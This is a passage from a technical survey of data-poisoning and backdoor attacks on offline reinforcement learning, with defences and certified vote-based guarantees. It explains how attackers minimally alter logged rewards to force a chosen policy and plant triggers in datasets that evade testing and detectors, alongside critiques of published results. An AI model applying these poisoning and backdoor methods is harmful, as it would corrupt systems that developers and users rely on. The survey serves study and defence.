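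AT-DPT trains a learner on many simulated tasks, each with its own attacker. In every round, the learner acts in all the tasks while the attackers alter some of the rewards it receives. Each attacker then updates its strategy to lower the learner's true return, with a penalty for changes beyond a budget. The learner updates its weights to predict the best action from the poisoned history. Against learned attackers in bandit problems, which have a single state, AT-DPT clearly outperformed both standard algorithms and algorithms designed for corrupted rewards. Sasnauskas and colleagues report that it is also robust against attackers that react to the learner's past actions, and in problems with several states.

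This is a stronger test than a fixed critic because the attackers learn to exploit the model being defended. Training also requires clean simulated tasks and an oracle that supplies the best action in each, which is much more than a log provides. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that logged trajectories with simulated attacks and near-optimal actions could be used instead. The learner can also try actions itself, unlike an offline learner.

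The attackers can choose the false reward, but they can act only at steps selected at random, each with probability ε. In a bandit problem, they can therefore falsify only about a fraction ε of any action's rewards, however rarely the learner takes that action. AT-DPT does not train against attackers who use their whole budget on one action, as the adversary did in the 50-action log.

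## Targeted attacks on rewards and rare transitions

The benchmark attacks change randomly chosen records, but an attacker who wants a particular outcome can choose which records to change. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) worked out how such an attacker could reach its goal with the smallest possible change to the rewards. Some later attacks work without knowledge of the learner's algorithm, and others alter states and actions instead of rewards.

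### The smallest change that makes a policy look optimal

Ma and colleagues' main victim is a learner without pessimism. It averages the logged rewards of each state-action pair to get $\hat R(s,a)$, takes the observed frequencies of next states as the transition probabilities $\hat P$, and finds the best policy in this estimated model. The attacker has read the log, knows the learner's procedure, and may change any reward but no states or actions. It chooses a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and solves

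$$\min_{r}\ \|r-r^0\|_\alpha \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a)+m \ \text{ for every } s \text{ and every } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s),$$

where $r^0$ are the original rewards, r the altered ones, and m > 0 a margin that makes the target policy the only optimal one. Q is the value of taking action a and following the target policy afterwards. The attacker computes it with the Bellman equation, using the model that the learner will estimate from the altered log and a factor γ that discounts later rewards at every step.

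The exponent α determines how the attacker measures its changes. The attacker minimises their total size if α = 1, their Euclidean length if α = 2, and the largest single change if α = ∞. These problems are all convex, so the attacker can find the best solution.

In the two-action log, the common action has 9,800 records with mean 0.6 and the rare one has 200 with mean 0.4. There is only one step, so Q is just the observed mean. To make the rare action lead by m = 0.1, the attacker has to move the two means by 0.3 in total. How it divides this between the records depends on what it wants to keep small:

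| What the attacker minimises | Change to the log | Records altered | Total change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 60 failures of the rare action become successes | 60 (0.6%) | 60 | 1 |
| Total change | Add 0.3 to each rare-action reward | 200 (2%) | 60 | 0.3 |
| Euclidean length | Add 0.294 to each rare-action reward, subtract 0.006 from each common-action reward | 10,000 (100%) | 118 | 0.294 |
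| Largest change | Add 0.15 to each rare-action reward, subtract 0.15 from each common-action reward | 10,000 (100%) | 1,500 | 0.15 |

The first attack also makes the smallest total change. All four attacks have the same effect on the learner, although the corruption fraction ranges from 0.6% to 100%. A guarantee for strong contamination at ε = 1% covers only the first attack. The third and fourth would be obvious in a log where every reward is 0 or 1, but much harder to notice in a log of sensor readings.

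Ma and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal attack that shifts all rewards for a given state-action pair by the same amount. A minimal attack can therefore change many records slightly, and a search for outliers within each pair's records would not detect it.

Pessimism does not make the attack much harder. An attacker who turns failures of the rare action into successes needs 41 edits to mislead a learner that compares plain averages, and 57 to mislead one that compares the lower ends of 95% intervals.

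### When an attack exists and what it costs

If every state-action pair appears at least once in the log, the attacker can make any policy optimal for the tabular learner. Ma and colleagues prove this by solving the Bellman equation for the rewards. Exactly one table of rewards produces any given table of action values, so the attacker can choose values that favour its target policy and compute the rewards from them. Ordinary rewards are enough. If the attacker sets the reward to 1 wherever the logged action agrees with the target policy and to 0 elsewhere, the target policy earns the maximum at every step, and any deviation earns 1 less.

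The attacker has less freedom when the learner's model has more structure. Ma and colleagues' second victim is a linear-quadratic regulator, a controller that assumes linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. It can only learn policies that make the action a linear function of the state plus a constant and that are optimal for some quadratic cost, so the attacker has to choose its target policy from this set.

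For the tabular learner, Ma and colleagues also bound the cost. Let Δ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target's action trails the best alternative in the clean log, plus m. The smallest total change then lies between

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\, n_{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\, N,$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records of the rarest pair and N the number in the whole log. In the two-action example, Δ is 0.3 and γ is 0, so the bounds are 30 and 1,500, and the true minimum is 60. The lower bound is proportional to the rarest pair's count, because an attacker who can use that pair has few records to outweigh.

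### Experiments with policy poisoning

In one of Ma and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent normally takes a long route to its goal to avoid cells that each have a reward of −10. The attacker wants it to take a shorter route through two of them. The log has one record for each state-action pair. When the attack's size is measured by the Euclidean norm, the attack raises rewards along the short route and lowers them along the long one. The changes have a norm of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards.

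When the attacker minimises the total change instead, it alters a single record, adding 3.27 to the reward for one action in the goal cell. The agent stays in that cell forever once it arrives and can collect the increased reward at every later step, so arriving sooner is worth the two penalties.

In a second grid world, the attacker directs the agent to the farther of two goals. The attack with the smallest total change alters 12 of 124 records.

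The regulator controls a simulated vehicle and learns from 400 records. On clean data it drives the vehicle to (0, 0), but the attacker wants it to stop at (0, 1). The dense version of the attack changes a typical reward by about 0.04, while rewards typically have a magnitude between 5 and 6, and the learned controller matches the target. A sparse version is equally effective and changes only 10 of the 400 rewards. The regulator fits one cost function to all its records, so the attacker does not need a rare state-action pair. Records with unusual states have the most influence on such a fit, which may be why changing ten rewards was enough.

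These problems are small and the attacker knows everything about the learner, so the results show what a minimal attack looks like more than how easy it would be to carry out.

### A defence based on the attacker's economy

When an attacker changes the rewards no more than necessary, the target policy beats the alternatives it had to overtake by exactly the margin m. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses this fact to defend a tabular learner. The learner considers every original reward table that a minimal attack could have turned into the observed one, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return across those tables.

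Suppose two actions have true mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and the learner receives the means directly instead of a log. With m = 0.1, the Euclidean attack changes them to 0.45 and 0.55. The second action now leads by exactly 0.1, so the learner treats every pair (0.45 + x, 0.55 − x) with x ≥ 0 as possible true means. If it takes the second action more than half the time, its worst-case expected reward has no lower limit, since x can be any size. Its best choice is to take each action with probability 1/2, which gives an expected reward of 0.5 for every x. Compared with always taking the second action, this reduces its loss relative to the best action from 0.2 to 0.1. Banihashem and colleagues' general bound gives the same figure when actions do not affect later states.

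The defence depends on the learner's guess of the largest margin the attacker might use. If the learner assumes at most 0.1 and the attacker uses 0.11, the learner takes the lead to be genuine and adopts the target policy. Banihashem and colleagues prove this for underestimates in general. To evade the defence in the example, the attacker only has to move each mean by 0.155 instead of 0.15. But a learner that allows for any margin will toss the coin on clean data too. A learner that doesn't know ε faces the same dilemma.

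Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence on a nine-state navigation task and a version of Ma and colleagues' grid world. In both, the defence clearly improved on the target policy whenever the assumed margin was large enough. Adding random noise to the rewards after the attack weakened the defence, because the leads no longer exactly equalled the margin and the learner missed some of them. Rewards estimated from a finite log always contain such noise.

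### Attacking an unknown algorithm

An attacker who supplies data will rarely know which algorithm will be trained on it. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) therefore assume that any good offline learner is pessimistic and so will find nearly the best policy among those the dataset covers. Under this assumption, the attacker only has to change which of those policies looks best by altering rewards.

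The "policy contrast attack" raises the rewards of actions in the dataset that resemble those of a bad policy and lowers the rewards of actions that resemble those of several good ones. The attacker trains all of these policies on the dataset, reversing the rewards to produce the bad one. The attack needs the full dataset. Its budget limits each change to twice the largest reward in the dataset, and limits the total change to the amount needed to reverse the sign of a random 30% of the rewards.

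Xu and colleagues tested three learners on D4RL logs, always with a different algorithm for the attacker. TD3+BC combines value maximisation with imitation, and CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers its value estimates for actions outside the log. The third learner was IQL. The scores were:

| Log and learner | Clean | Random 30% reversed | Policy contrast | Stronger of two attacks adapted from online learning |
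|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 81.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 88.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.7 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | 37.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The policy contrast attack lowered scores by 32% and random reversal by 15%. Most of the damage from random reversal occurred in the setting in the last row. In the other five settings, random reversal lowered scores by 3% and policy contrast by 25%, with the same total change. Earlier papers on robust methods tested with random reversal, and these results suggest that this test makes most learners look safer than they are.

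Adapted attacks can do more damage than the policy contrast attack. On the HalfCheetah medium-replay dataset, IQL kept 85% of its score under policy contrast but almost none under one of the adapted attacks, so testing with policy contrast alone would have made IQL look robust on that dataset.

The CQL result on the Walker2d medium log fits the survival instinct described earlier. A single competent policy produced that log, and reversing every reward lowered the score only to 67.7. In another test with four learners on one Hopper log, AWAC did much better than the others. Like IQL, AWAC imitates the logged actions and gives more weight to those that did well, which makes it harder to attack through rewards alone.

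### Removing rare behaviour from the log

Imitation offers less protection when the attacker can change states and actions. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the coverage of the log. The attacker groups similar state-action pairs, looks for short sequences that occur rarely, and alters those records slightly so that they resemble common behaviour. The learner then has fewer examples of how to act in unusual situations.

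The attack was tested on Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah and a lane-driving task in the Carla simulator. The learners were CQL, behaviour cloning, and two methods that keep the policy close to the logged actions, BCQ and BEAR. Altering 1% of the data by at most 5% cut the average return by 83%, or by 90% when the attacker grouped the data using features from an agent it had trained on the clean log. Altering 5% of the data raised these reductions only to 89% and 93%.

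Zhou and colleagues' results for behaviour cloning are hard to reconcile with other work. They report losses of 67% to 89% after small changes to 1% of the records. Such changes should hardly affect a learner that simply imitates the log. Yang and colleagues' benchmark corrupted 30% of the records and allowed much larger changes, yet cloning lost on average 0.4% of its score under random corruption and 13% under adversarial corruption. Zhou and colleagues used different logs and deliberately chose which records to change, but the difference is still surprisingly large.

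Another test by Zhou and colleagues raises the same doubt. They limited the attacker to a random stretch containing 1% of the Walker2d data, and CQL's return still fell by 70%. Their table combines this limit with poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, so the rate must refer to the part the attacker could reach. A rate of 1% would then mean about 100 altered steps in a log of a million. They list one random seed for each simulator, and a single training run can fail for reasons unrelated to the attack. Researchers should repeat these experiments with several seeds before relying on the exact figures.

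### Does poor coverage make errors grow exponentially?

Zhou and colleagues derive their attack from a bound on the learner's error. Let C be the coverage ratio of a policy, defined as κ is for a table. They start from a known result in which the policy's error is at most proportional to C. For sequences of l steps they define a similar coefficient $C_\tau$, and write

$$\text{error over the sequence} \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}\,C_\tau}{1-\gamma}\,e \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}\,C^{\,l}}{1-\gamma}\,e,$$

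where e is the regression error on the log. They conclude that insufficient coverage of sequences amplifies errors exponentially.

The upper bound grows exponentially, but the actual error may be far below it. The single-step result implies a much lower bound for long sequences. If a sequence starts at a point drawn from the policy's own discounted visits, each later step adds at most as much discounted error as the single-step bound allows, so the total grows no faster than l times C. With C = 10 and five steps, the factor is 50 instead of 100,000.

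The coefficient also measures the attack's effect poorly, because it counts only sequences still in the log. Suppose a policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the records, a ratio of 100. If the attacker removes all of those records, the pair drops out of the calculation and the coefficient falls, even though coverage has become worse.

The experiments do not support exponential growth either. Altering five consecutive steps of a sequence cut CQL's return on Walker2d by 85%, and altering five separate steps cut it by 83%. Behaviour cloning's return fell as far as the other methods' did, but it has no value estimates, so errors in them cannot explain its fall. Deleting the rare sequences did less damage than altering them, which suggests that the false records do harm beyond the loss of coverage. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the altered records also distort the common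 patterns.

### A few large changes or many small ones

*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, technical report, December 2025) compares concentrated and spread attacks more directly. It measures a record's importance by its temporal-difference error, the gap between the learner's value estimate for the record and the regression target. If the attacker maximises the sum of each change times its record's error, with a limit on the sum of the squared changes, the best allocation makes each change proportional to that error.

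They tested seven combinations of how many records the attacker alters and by how much, with the product of the two held fixed. The returns on Walker2d, averaged over five seeds, include these for the two extremes:

| Learner | Clean | 1% altered, magnitude 0.5 | 10% altered, magnitude 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 681 | 2,693 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 522 | 2,382 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 411 | 2,216 |
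| IQL | 1,779 | 1,197 | 1,527 |

All four learners did much worse when the attacker altered a tenth as many records, although the lower corruption fraction alone would suggest that they should do better.

However, the comparison favours the concentrated attack. Qiu and colleagues define the attacker's budget as the sum of squared changes, and the 1% setting uses ten times as much as the 10% setting. They did not test an equal-budget attack on 10% of the records, which would change each one by about 0.16.

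When 1% of the records were corrupted at a fixed magnitude, CQL's return was 3,152 with random noise, 2,129 with harmful changes to randomly chosen records, and 929 with the same kind of changes to the records with the largest temporal-difference errors. The last two attacks differ only in which records they change, so that choice accounts for the drop of 1,200. Making the changes proportional to the errors reduced the return further, to 681.

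Temporal-difference error does not measure how rare a record is, although the lower bound for every algorithm depends on rarity. Qiu and colleagues start from a formula that estimates a record's influence by multiplying its error by an inverse matrix, but they drop the matrix because it requires too much computation for a neural network. In the tabular case, the matrix divides the error by the state-action pair's share of the dataset. Without it, their attack selects records with large errors, however many similar records the dataset contains.

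Spreading changes over more records can help the attacker. When Xu and colleagues halved the largest change allowed to any one reward but kept the total change fixed, their attack became slightly more effective on the two logs they tried. They suggest that smaller changes to more records let the attacker affect how good more policies look. The best spread seems to depend on the attack and on how the learner uses the data.

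Qiu and colleagues announce tests on three robots but report results only for Walker2d, and they give no data to support their statement that the attack evades detection. They say that proportional changes did best in every configuration, but in one CQL setting the simpler attack reduced the return further, to 859 compared with 924. Their formula would change almost every record, and they do not explain how this fits with altering only 1% of them. They also credit BAFFLE, a backdoor attack, and Liu and colleagues' paper on certified defence to the wrong authors.

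### What the attacks imply for robust algorithms

Most of the algorithms attacked in these experiments had no guarantee against corruption. Their failures show that the corruption fraction alone predicts damage poorly, but they do not contradict the theorems about R-LSVI or CR-PEVI. Those theorems allow for the worst placement of the false records, which is why coverage appears in the bounds next to ε or ζ. The bounds can also be too weak to rule out such losses, because they grow with d, and a neural network that controls a robot from continuous measurements has no small d.

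No published work seems to test R-LSVI, CR-PEVI or RIQL against the attacks in this section. The closest test is Yang and colleagues' adversarial benchmark, which does not target particular records. In a related setting, *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) attacked agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. The attack stayed effective under the filters and the robust training method they tried.

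Suppose a pessimistic learner on the two-action log also subtracts the allowance ε/p from each action's estimated value, with ε set to 1%. We can calculate the effect without running a test. An attacker who can only edit rewards now needs about 1,800 edits to make the learner take the rare action, up from 57 without the allowance. The attacker must turn all 120 of that action's failures into successes and about 1,700 of the common action's successes into failures. An attacker who can replace whole records needs only about 210 replacements, because fake records of the rare action also shrink its allowance. Those replacements make up 2.1% of the log, about twice the level the learner was set to withstand.

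The deep robust methods may do less well. Zhou and colleagues' attack changes each record by at most 5%, so it may create few errors large enough for RIQL's Huber loss to limit. Uncertainty weights could even help the attacker by reducing the influence of any genuine rare records the attack leaves in place.

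## Backdoors in offline datasets

In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants a policy that earns its usual return on ordinary observations and acts badly only when a trigger appears, such as a small white square in the corner of a camera image. A developer who tests the policy without the trigger finds nothing wrong, whereas they would notice an attack that lowered the policy's return everywhere.

### BAFFLE

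*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022; published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only the dataset. In its threat model, the attacker supplies or maintains a public dataset but has no access to the environment or the training process. Developers download the data, train a policy, test it under normal conditions and deploy it. The attacker then shows the trigger to the deployed policy, for example by putting a small sign on the road.

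The altered records combine the trigger with a harmful action and a high reward, so the learner associates the trigger with that action. Gong and colleagues altered a random 10% of each log and tested nine offline algorithms on the Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d robots and on lane driving in the Carla simulator. The performance drops in the table were measured with the trigger present for 20 consecutive steps, which is 2% of a robot episode and about 10% of a drive. The fine-tuning results are for a trigger that appears every 20 steps.

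| Task | Fall in normal return | Fall when the trigger appears | Change in triggered return after fine-tuning | Average F1 score of detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.6% | 63.2% | +3.4% | 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3% | 53.9% | +8.1% | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 64.7% | −0.9% | 0.21 |
| Carla lane driving | 0.7% | 47.4% | +1.2% | 0.34 |

Without the trigger, return fell by 3.4% on average, which a developer could easily put down to chance. When the trigger appeared, every algorithm lost much more: behaviour cloning lost 60%, IQL 53%, CQL 50% and SAC-off 44%, though SAC-off had barely learned the tasks. Imitation doesn't protect IQL here as it did against false rewards in the two-action log, where the logged actions were genuine, because the attacker now writes the actions as well.

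The corruption fraction ε does not reliably predict the damage from a backdoor. Nearly all records that show the trigger come from the attacker, so contamination among those records is close to 100% whether ε is 10% or 1%. However, a neural network may need many such records to learn the association.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the trigger does harm simply by disturbing the observation, by showing it to agents trained on clean data. With the trigger at every 20th step, these agents lost 3.3% of their return, while agents trained on poisoned data lost 27.4%, so most of the damage comes from the backdoor.

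Fine-tuning the poisoned agents on clean records barely helped. A likely reason is that those records do not contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts what the agents learned about it. The fine-tuning was also only a tenth as long as the original training.

The detectors look for unusual patterns in a network's response to triggered observations. An F1 score combines the share of flagged observations that contain the trigger with the share of triggered observations that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. Individual scores varied widely around the averages. One detector, activation clustering, scored 1.0 on the CQL driving agent and 0 on several others. A third method, Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, identified only two of the 36 poisoned agents.

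Gong and colleagues suggest that data owners publish a cryptographic hash of each dataset so users can check their copy. This would expose later tampering, but not a backdoor that the publisher planted.

### A smaller budget

Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, a technical report from January 2026, halved the budget to 5%. Like the earlier report by Qiu and colleagues, it concentrates on records with large temporal-difference errors. The victims were CQL, IQL and BCQ. The table gives returns without the trigger and then with the trigger at every tenth step:

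| Task | Learner | BAFFLE, 10% altered | CS-GBA, 5% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | CQL | 3,402 / 1,336 | 3,430 / 452 |
| Walker2d | IQL | 1,227 / 511 | 1,429 / 141 |
| Walker2d | BCQ | 2,052 / 1,081 | 2,035 / 372 |
| HalfCheetah | CQL | 4,695 / 2,944 | 4,726 / 2,873 |
| HalfCheetah | IQL | 4,641 / 3,367 | 4,672 / 2,395 |
| HalfCheetah | BCQ | 4,591 / 3,569 | 4,607 / 3,288 |
| Hopper | CQL | 951 / 29 | 1,941 / 33 |
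| Hopper | IQL | 1,006 / 37 | 1,057 / 35 |
| Hopper | BCQ | 2,157 / 2,043 | 2,174 / 1,139 |

The effect depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. On Walker2d, CQL's return fell to 452 when the trigger appeared every 10 steps, but only to 3,166 when it appeared every 20.

Which records were altered also mattered, at least for frequent triggers. When Zhao and colleagues altered a random 5% of records instead, CQL's triggered return on Walker2d was 2,972 rather than 452. With a trigger lasting 20 consecutive steps, the choice of records made almost no difference (1,803 and 1,791).

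A larger poisoning budget ε made the attack easier to notice. Altering 10% of the records instead of 5% cut CQL's normal return from 3,430 to 2,382 on Walker2d and from 1,941 to 937 on Hopper. A smaller ε can therefore suit a backdoor attacker better.

These figures are less certain than Gong and colleagues' results, because Zhao and colleagues don't report the variation across training runs and didn't test their trigger on agents trained on clean data. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from the disturbance itself rather than the backdoor. On Walker2d this effect is probably small, since the same trigger caused a much smaller drop in agents trained with randomly chosen records.

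### Why a bound on return allows a backdoor

None of these learners has a guarantee against corruption, but such a guarantee would not rule out a backdoor either. It limits the suboptimality gap, and return depends only on the states that a policy visits:

$$V_1^{\pi}(s_1)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_h^{\pi}(s)\,\pi_h(a\mid s)\,r_h(s,a),$$

where $d_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that policy π is in state s at step h in the uncorrupted environment.

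Let T be a set of states that the comparison policy $\tilde\pi$ never visits there, and let a second policy copy $\tilde\pi$ outside T and do whatever the attacker wants inside T. Both policies start in the same state and take the same actions, so neither enters T, their returns are equal, and the gap is exactly 0. The second policy therefore satisfies every upper bound on the gap, however small ε is. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, define a backdoor policy similarly, as one that agrees with an expert in every state the expert visits in clean operation.

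A car that makes a single decision is enough to show this:

| State | Probability in the clean environment | Comparison policy | Policy with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain road | 1 | Keeps its lane, reward 1 | Keeps its lane, reward 1 |
| Road with a sticker | 0 | Keeps its lane, reward 1 | Leaves its lane, reward 0 |

Both policies have an expected return of 1. Once someone puts a sticker on the road, the second one earns 0.

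An attacker can produce this policy with few records. Suppose a log has 10,000 decisions on plain roads, and the car keeps its lane in 8,000 of them. The attacker replaces 100 records with invented ones in which the car sees a sticker, leaves its lane and earns a reward of 1. These are the only data about stickers. When the car sees a sticker, the 95% lower bound on the expected reward for leaving the lane is 0.86, and there are no records of keeping the lane, so a pessimistic learner leaves it. Coverage is still good by the usual measure, with κ = 1.25.

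The allowance ε/p, which fixed the two-action example, helps only partly here. The invented records make up 1% of the log, so at ε = 1% the allowance is 1 and the lower bound for leaving the lane drops below 0. The learner also has no data on keeping the lane near a sticker, so after clipping both actions have a value of 0. The false records no longer make the harmful action look better, but the learner has no basis for choosing the safe one. The guarantee holds for either action, and a learner that breaks ties in favour of actions in the log will leave the lane.

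### Was the guarantee meant to cover the trigger?

A backdoor arguably doesn't contradict these theorems. The trigger had probability zero in the environment they describe, so a deployment where it appears is a different environment, which their guarantees don't cover. In Uddin and colleagues' model, the difference is that the attacker perturbs what the policy observes, while the environment still transitions from the true state.

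The reply is right about the theorems, but it should not reassure the user much, because the same attacker poisons the log and later changes the environment, and plans the poisoning with that change in mind.

The reply also depends on the trigger's probability being exactly zero. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) considers triggers that fall within the normal range of observations but depend on conditions that very rarely occur naturally. Such a trigger is part of the theorem's environment, but the bound barely constrains it. If the trigger appears in a share q of episodes and reduces the return by Δ each time, it lowers the expected return by only qΔ. A bound B on the gap therefore allows the backdoor whenever q is at most B/Δ. In the two-action log, the better of the two bounds was still 0.02 with unlimited data. A trigger that loses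 the full reward of 1 could appear in 2% of decisions within that bound, and an attacker could then show it at every decision.

### Covering a set of observations

Certificates for single actions instead guarantee the policy's action in particular states. The user has to name those states in advance, which is difficult when only the attacker knows the trigger.

A guarantee could instead cover every observation within a set. R-LSVI's guarantee under uniform coverage nearly does this, because its error bound for each action value also holds in states the policy never visits, with or without a trigger. But the bound requires clean data about whatever feature represents the trigger, and a linear model that still holds when the trigger is present. In the sticker example, the clean log contains no stickers, so ξ is 0 and the guarantee does not apply.

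Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee that does cover triggers. Ordinary observations often vary in only a few directions, which together form a "safe subspace". The defender estimates this subspace from clean interactions and projects every new observation onto it before the policy sees it. This removes any trigger that lies entirely outside the subspace. For all such triggers, in Uddin and colleagues' statement of the result, the return falls short of the optimum by at most

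$$\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>m}\lambda_i}\;+\;\text{estimation error}.$$

Here m is the dimension of the subspace, $\lambda_i$ is the variance of clean observations in direction i, L limits how quickly the policy's output changes with the observation, and γ is the discount factor. The bound does not depend on the fraction of training data the attacker altered, but its constants are large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no return exceeds 100, so the first term is informative only if L times the square root is below 0.01. The defender also needs a clean environment to interact with, which an offline learner usually lacks.

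Uddin and colleagues applied this defence to controllers for mobile networks, whose observations consist of 160 measurements. Against four attacks, it recovered all of the lost return when the triggers lay outside the safe subspace. That is almost true by construction, since the experimenters had first removed the part of each trigger that the projection would keep. When they left the triggers whole, the results were very different:

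| Attack | Size of the trigger's part outside the subspace, relative to the whole | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct clean observations, recovered at least 94% in all four cases, but it has no such guarantee. The defence also depends on trustworthy calibration data. When 10% of those data were contaminated, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to 0%, although recovery from Q-Incept rose from 0% to 33%. Estimating the safe subspace from the poisoned log itself is therefore a considerable risk.

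Gong and colleagues tested Bharti and colleagues' projection against BAFFLE on eight of their nine algorithms. Based on the sum of their reported returns, the projection recovered 16% of the lost return on Hopper, 21% on HalfCheetah, 12% on Walker2d and 60% in the driving task. In the robot tasks, the trigger sets a few sensor readings to ordinary values, which may place much of the trigger inside the safe subspace.

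### Detecting backdoors before and during deployment

Other recent defences offer no guarantee but make weaker assumptions about the trigger. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy's action probabilities with statistics from clean runs. If they differ markedly for several steps in a row, the defence sometimes replaces the policy's action with one that was typical in clean runs. In the Atari game Breakout, a backdoor cut the average score from 445 to 33, and the defence raised it to 518. Bharti and colleagues' projection raised it to 221 but halved the score when no trigger was present.

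A backdoor need not shift action probabilities when the trigger is absent, although Yu and colleagues argue that it inevitably does. In the sticker example, the two policies behave identically on plain roads. The shift is more likely a by-product of how current attacks train the policy, and a careful attacker might avoid it. Yu and colleagues leave for future work the case where attackers try to minimise the shift.

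A defender with a simulator can look for the trigger before deployment. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses tree search to find sequences of inputs that make the policy fail, including triggers that unfold over many steps. At run time, the defence checks for these sequences and plans a different action when one appears. It needs neither clean data nor access to the policy's parameters. In a contest between simulated humanoids, it found triggers in over 99% of tests and raised the win rate under attack from 35% to 53%. Finding no trigger does not prove there is no backdoor, and many users of offline learning have no good simulator.

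Robots that learn from recorded demonstrations are closer to the offline setting. *TMT* (October 2026) monitors policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. It learns what the network's internal signals look like in harmless runs and raises an alarm when they deviate. One of the attacks it was tested on, GoBA, plants its backdoor by poisoning demonstrations, much as BAFFLE does. On tasks the detector had not seen, it caught 83% of the runs triggered by GoBA, with false alarms in 9% of harmless runs. For two other attacks, it caught 100% and 74% of triggered runs, with false alarms in 0.6% and 0% of harmless runs.

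*TMT* also includes a way to remove a backdoor. The defender records the poisoned policy's actions on clean observations, then trains a copy to take the same actions when the trigger is present. This raised success on triggered tasks to 92–96% and changed success on clean tasks by at most 2.2%. Unlike fine-tuning on clean data, this method trains the policy on the correct actions for triggered observations, but the defender must already be able to reproduce the trigger.

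## Certificates that count poisoned trajectories

The guarantees for R-LSVI and CR-PEVI cover every environment that meets their assumptions, but they contain unspecified constants, so a user cannot calculate from them how many false records a particular policy withstands. A certificate, which the user computes for one trained system, gives such a number, for example five trajectories.

A suboptimality bound limits how far a policy falls short of a good one, whereas a certificate limits how far poisoning can move the policy from what the same method would have learned from clean data. For example, a method that returns an always-brake driving policy whatever the log contains has a perfect certificate, because no change to the log affects the policy.

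### Partition, train and vote

COPA, the method of Wu and colleagues, was the first to provide such certificates for offline reinforcement learning. It adapts a defence for image classifiers that Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation*:

1. Assign each trajectory to one of u partitions by a fixed rule.
2. Train a separate policy on each partition.
3. In each state, take the action that most of the policies choose.

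For Atari games, the rule sums all pixel values in a trajectory and takes the remainder after dividing by u. The assignment depends only on the trajectory, so adding or removing one trajectory changes one partition and at most one policy's vote. The trajectories need not be independent of each other, as *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) points out for partitioned data in general.

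If the winning action a has $n_a$ votes, the vote tolerates

$$K = \min_{b \ne a}\left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - \mathbf{1}[b \text{ wins ties}]}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where b runs over the other actions. Suppose a car with 50 policies approaches a pedestrian. Thirty policies vote to brake, 18 to keep going and two to accelerate. Each policy that the attacker turns can move one vote from braking to keeping going, which shrinks the margin of 12 by two. After five changes the vote is 25 to 23, and a sixth makes it a tie. If keeping going wins ties, the vote therefore tolerates five changes. A replaced trajectory counts as two changes, so the certificate covers two replacements.

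The calculation assumes that one poisoned trajectory can change a policy's vote to any other action. Wu and colleagues prove that no larger number of poisoned trajectories can be certified for every learning algorithm, because with at least one algorithm, one more poisoned trajectory changes the chosen action.

### Voting over recent states

The margin is often smallest in bottleneck states, where a wrong move does the most harm. Two COPA variants enlarge the margin by also counting votes from earlier states. One adds up the votes over a fixed number of recent states, and the other chooses the number of states at each step to maximize the average margin.

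Wu and colleagues illustrate this with six policies and two actions. In the current state the policies split three to three, so changing one policy can alter the decision. Over the last seven states, however, the first action leads by 36 votes to 6. By corrupting one policy, the attacker can shift this 30-vote margin by up to 14, so the vote tolerates two corrupted policies. The variant with a flexible window tolerates only one, because the attacker can also influence which window it uses. If the attacker corrupts two policies, the current state alone has the widest average margin, with five votes to one for the other action.

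Votes from earlier steps help only if the right action rarely changes between steps. This is true in Freeway, where a chicken mostly walks forward across a road, but not in Breakout, where the paddle keeps changing direction.

### A lower bound on return

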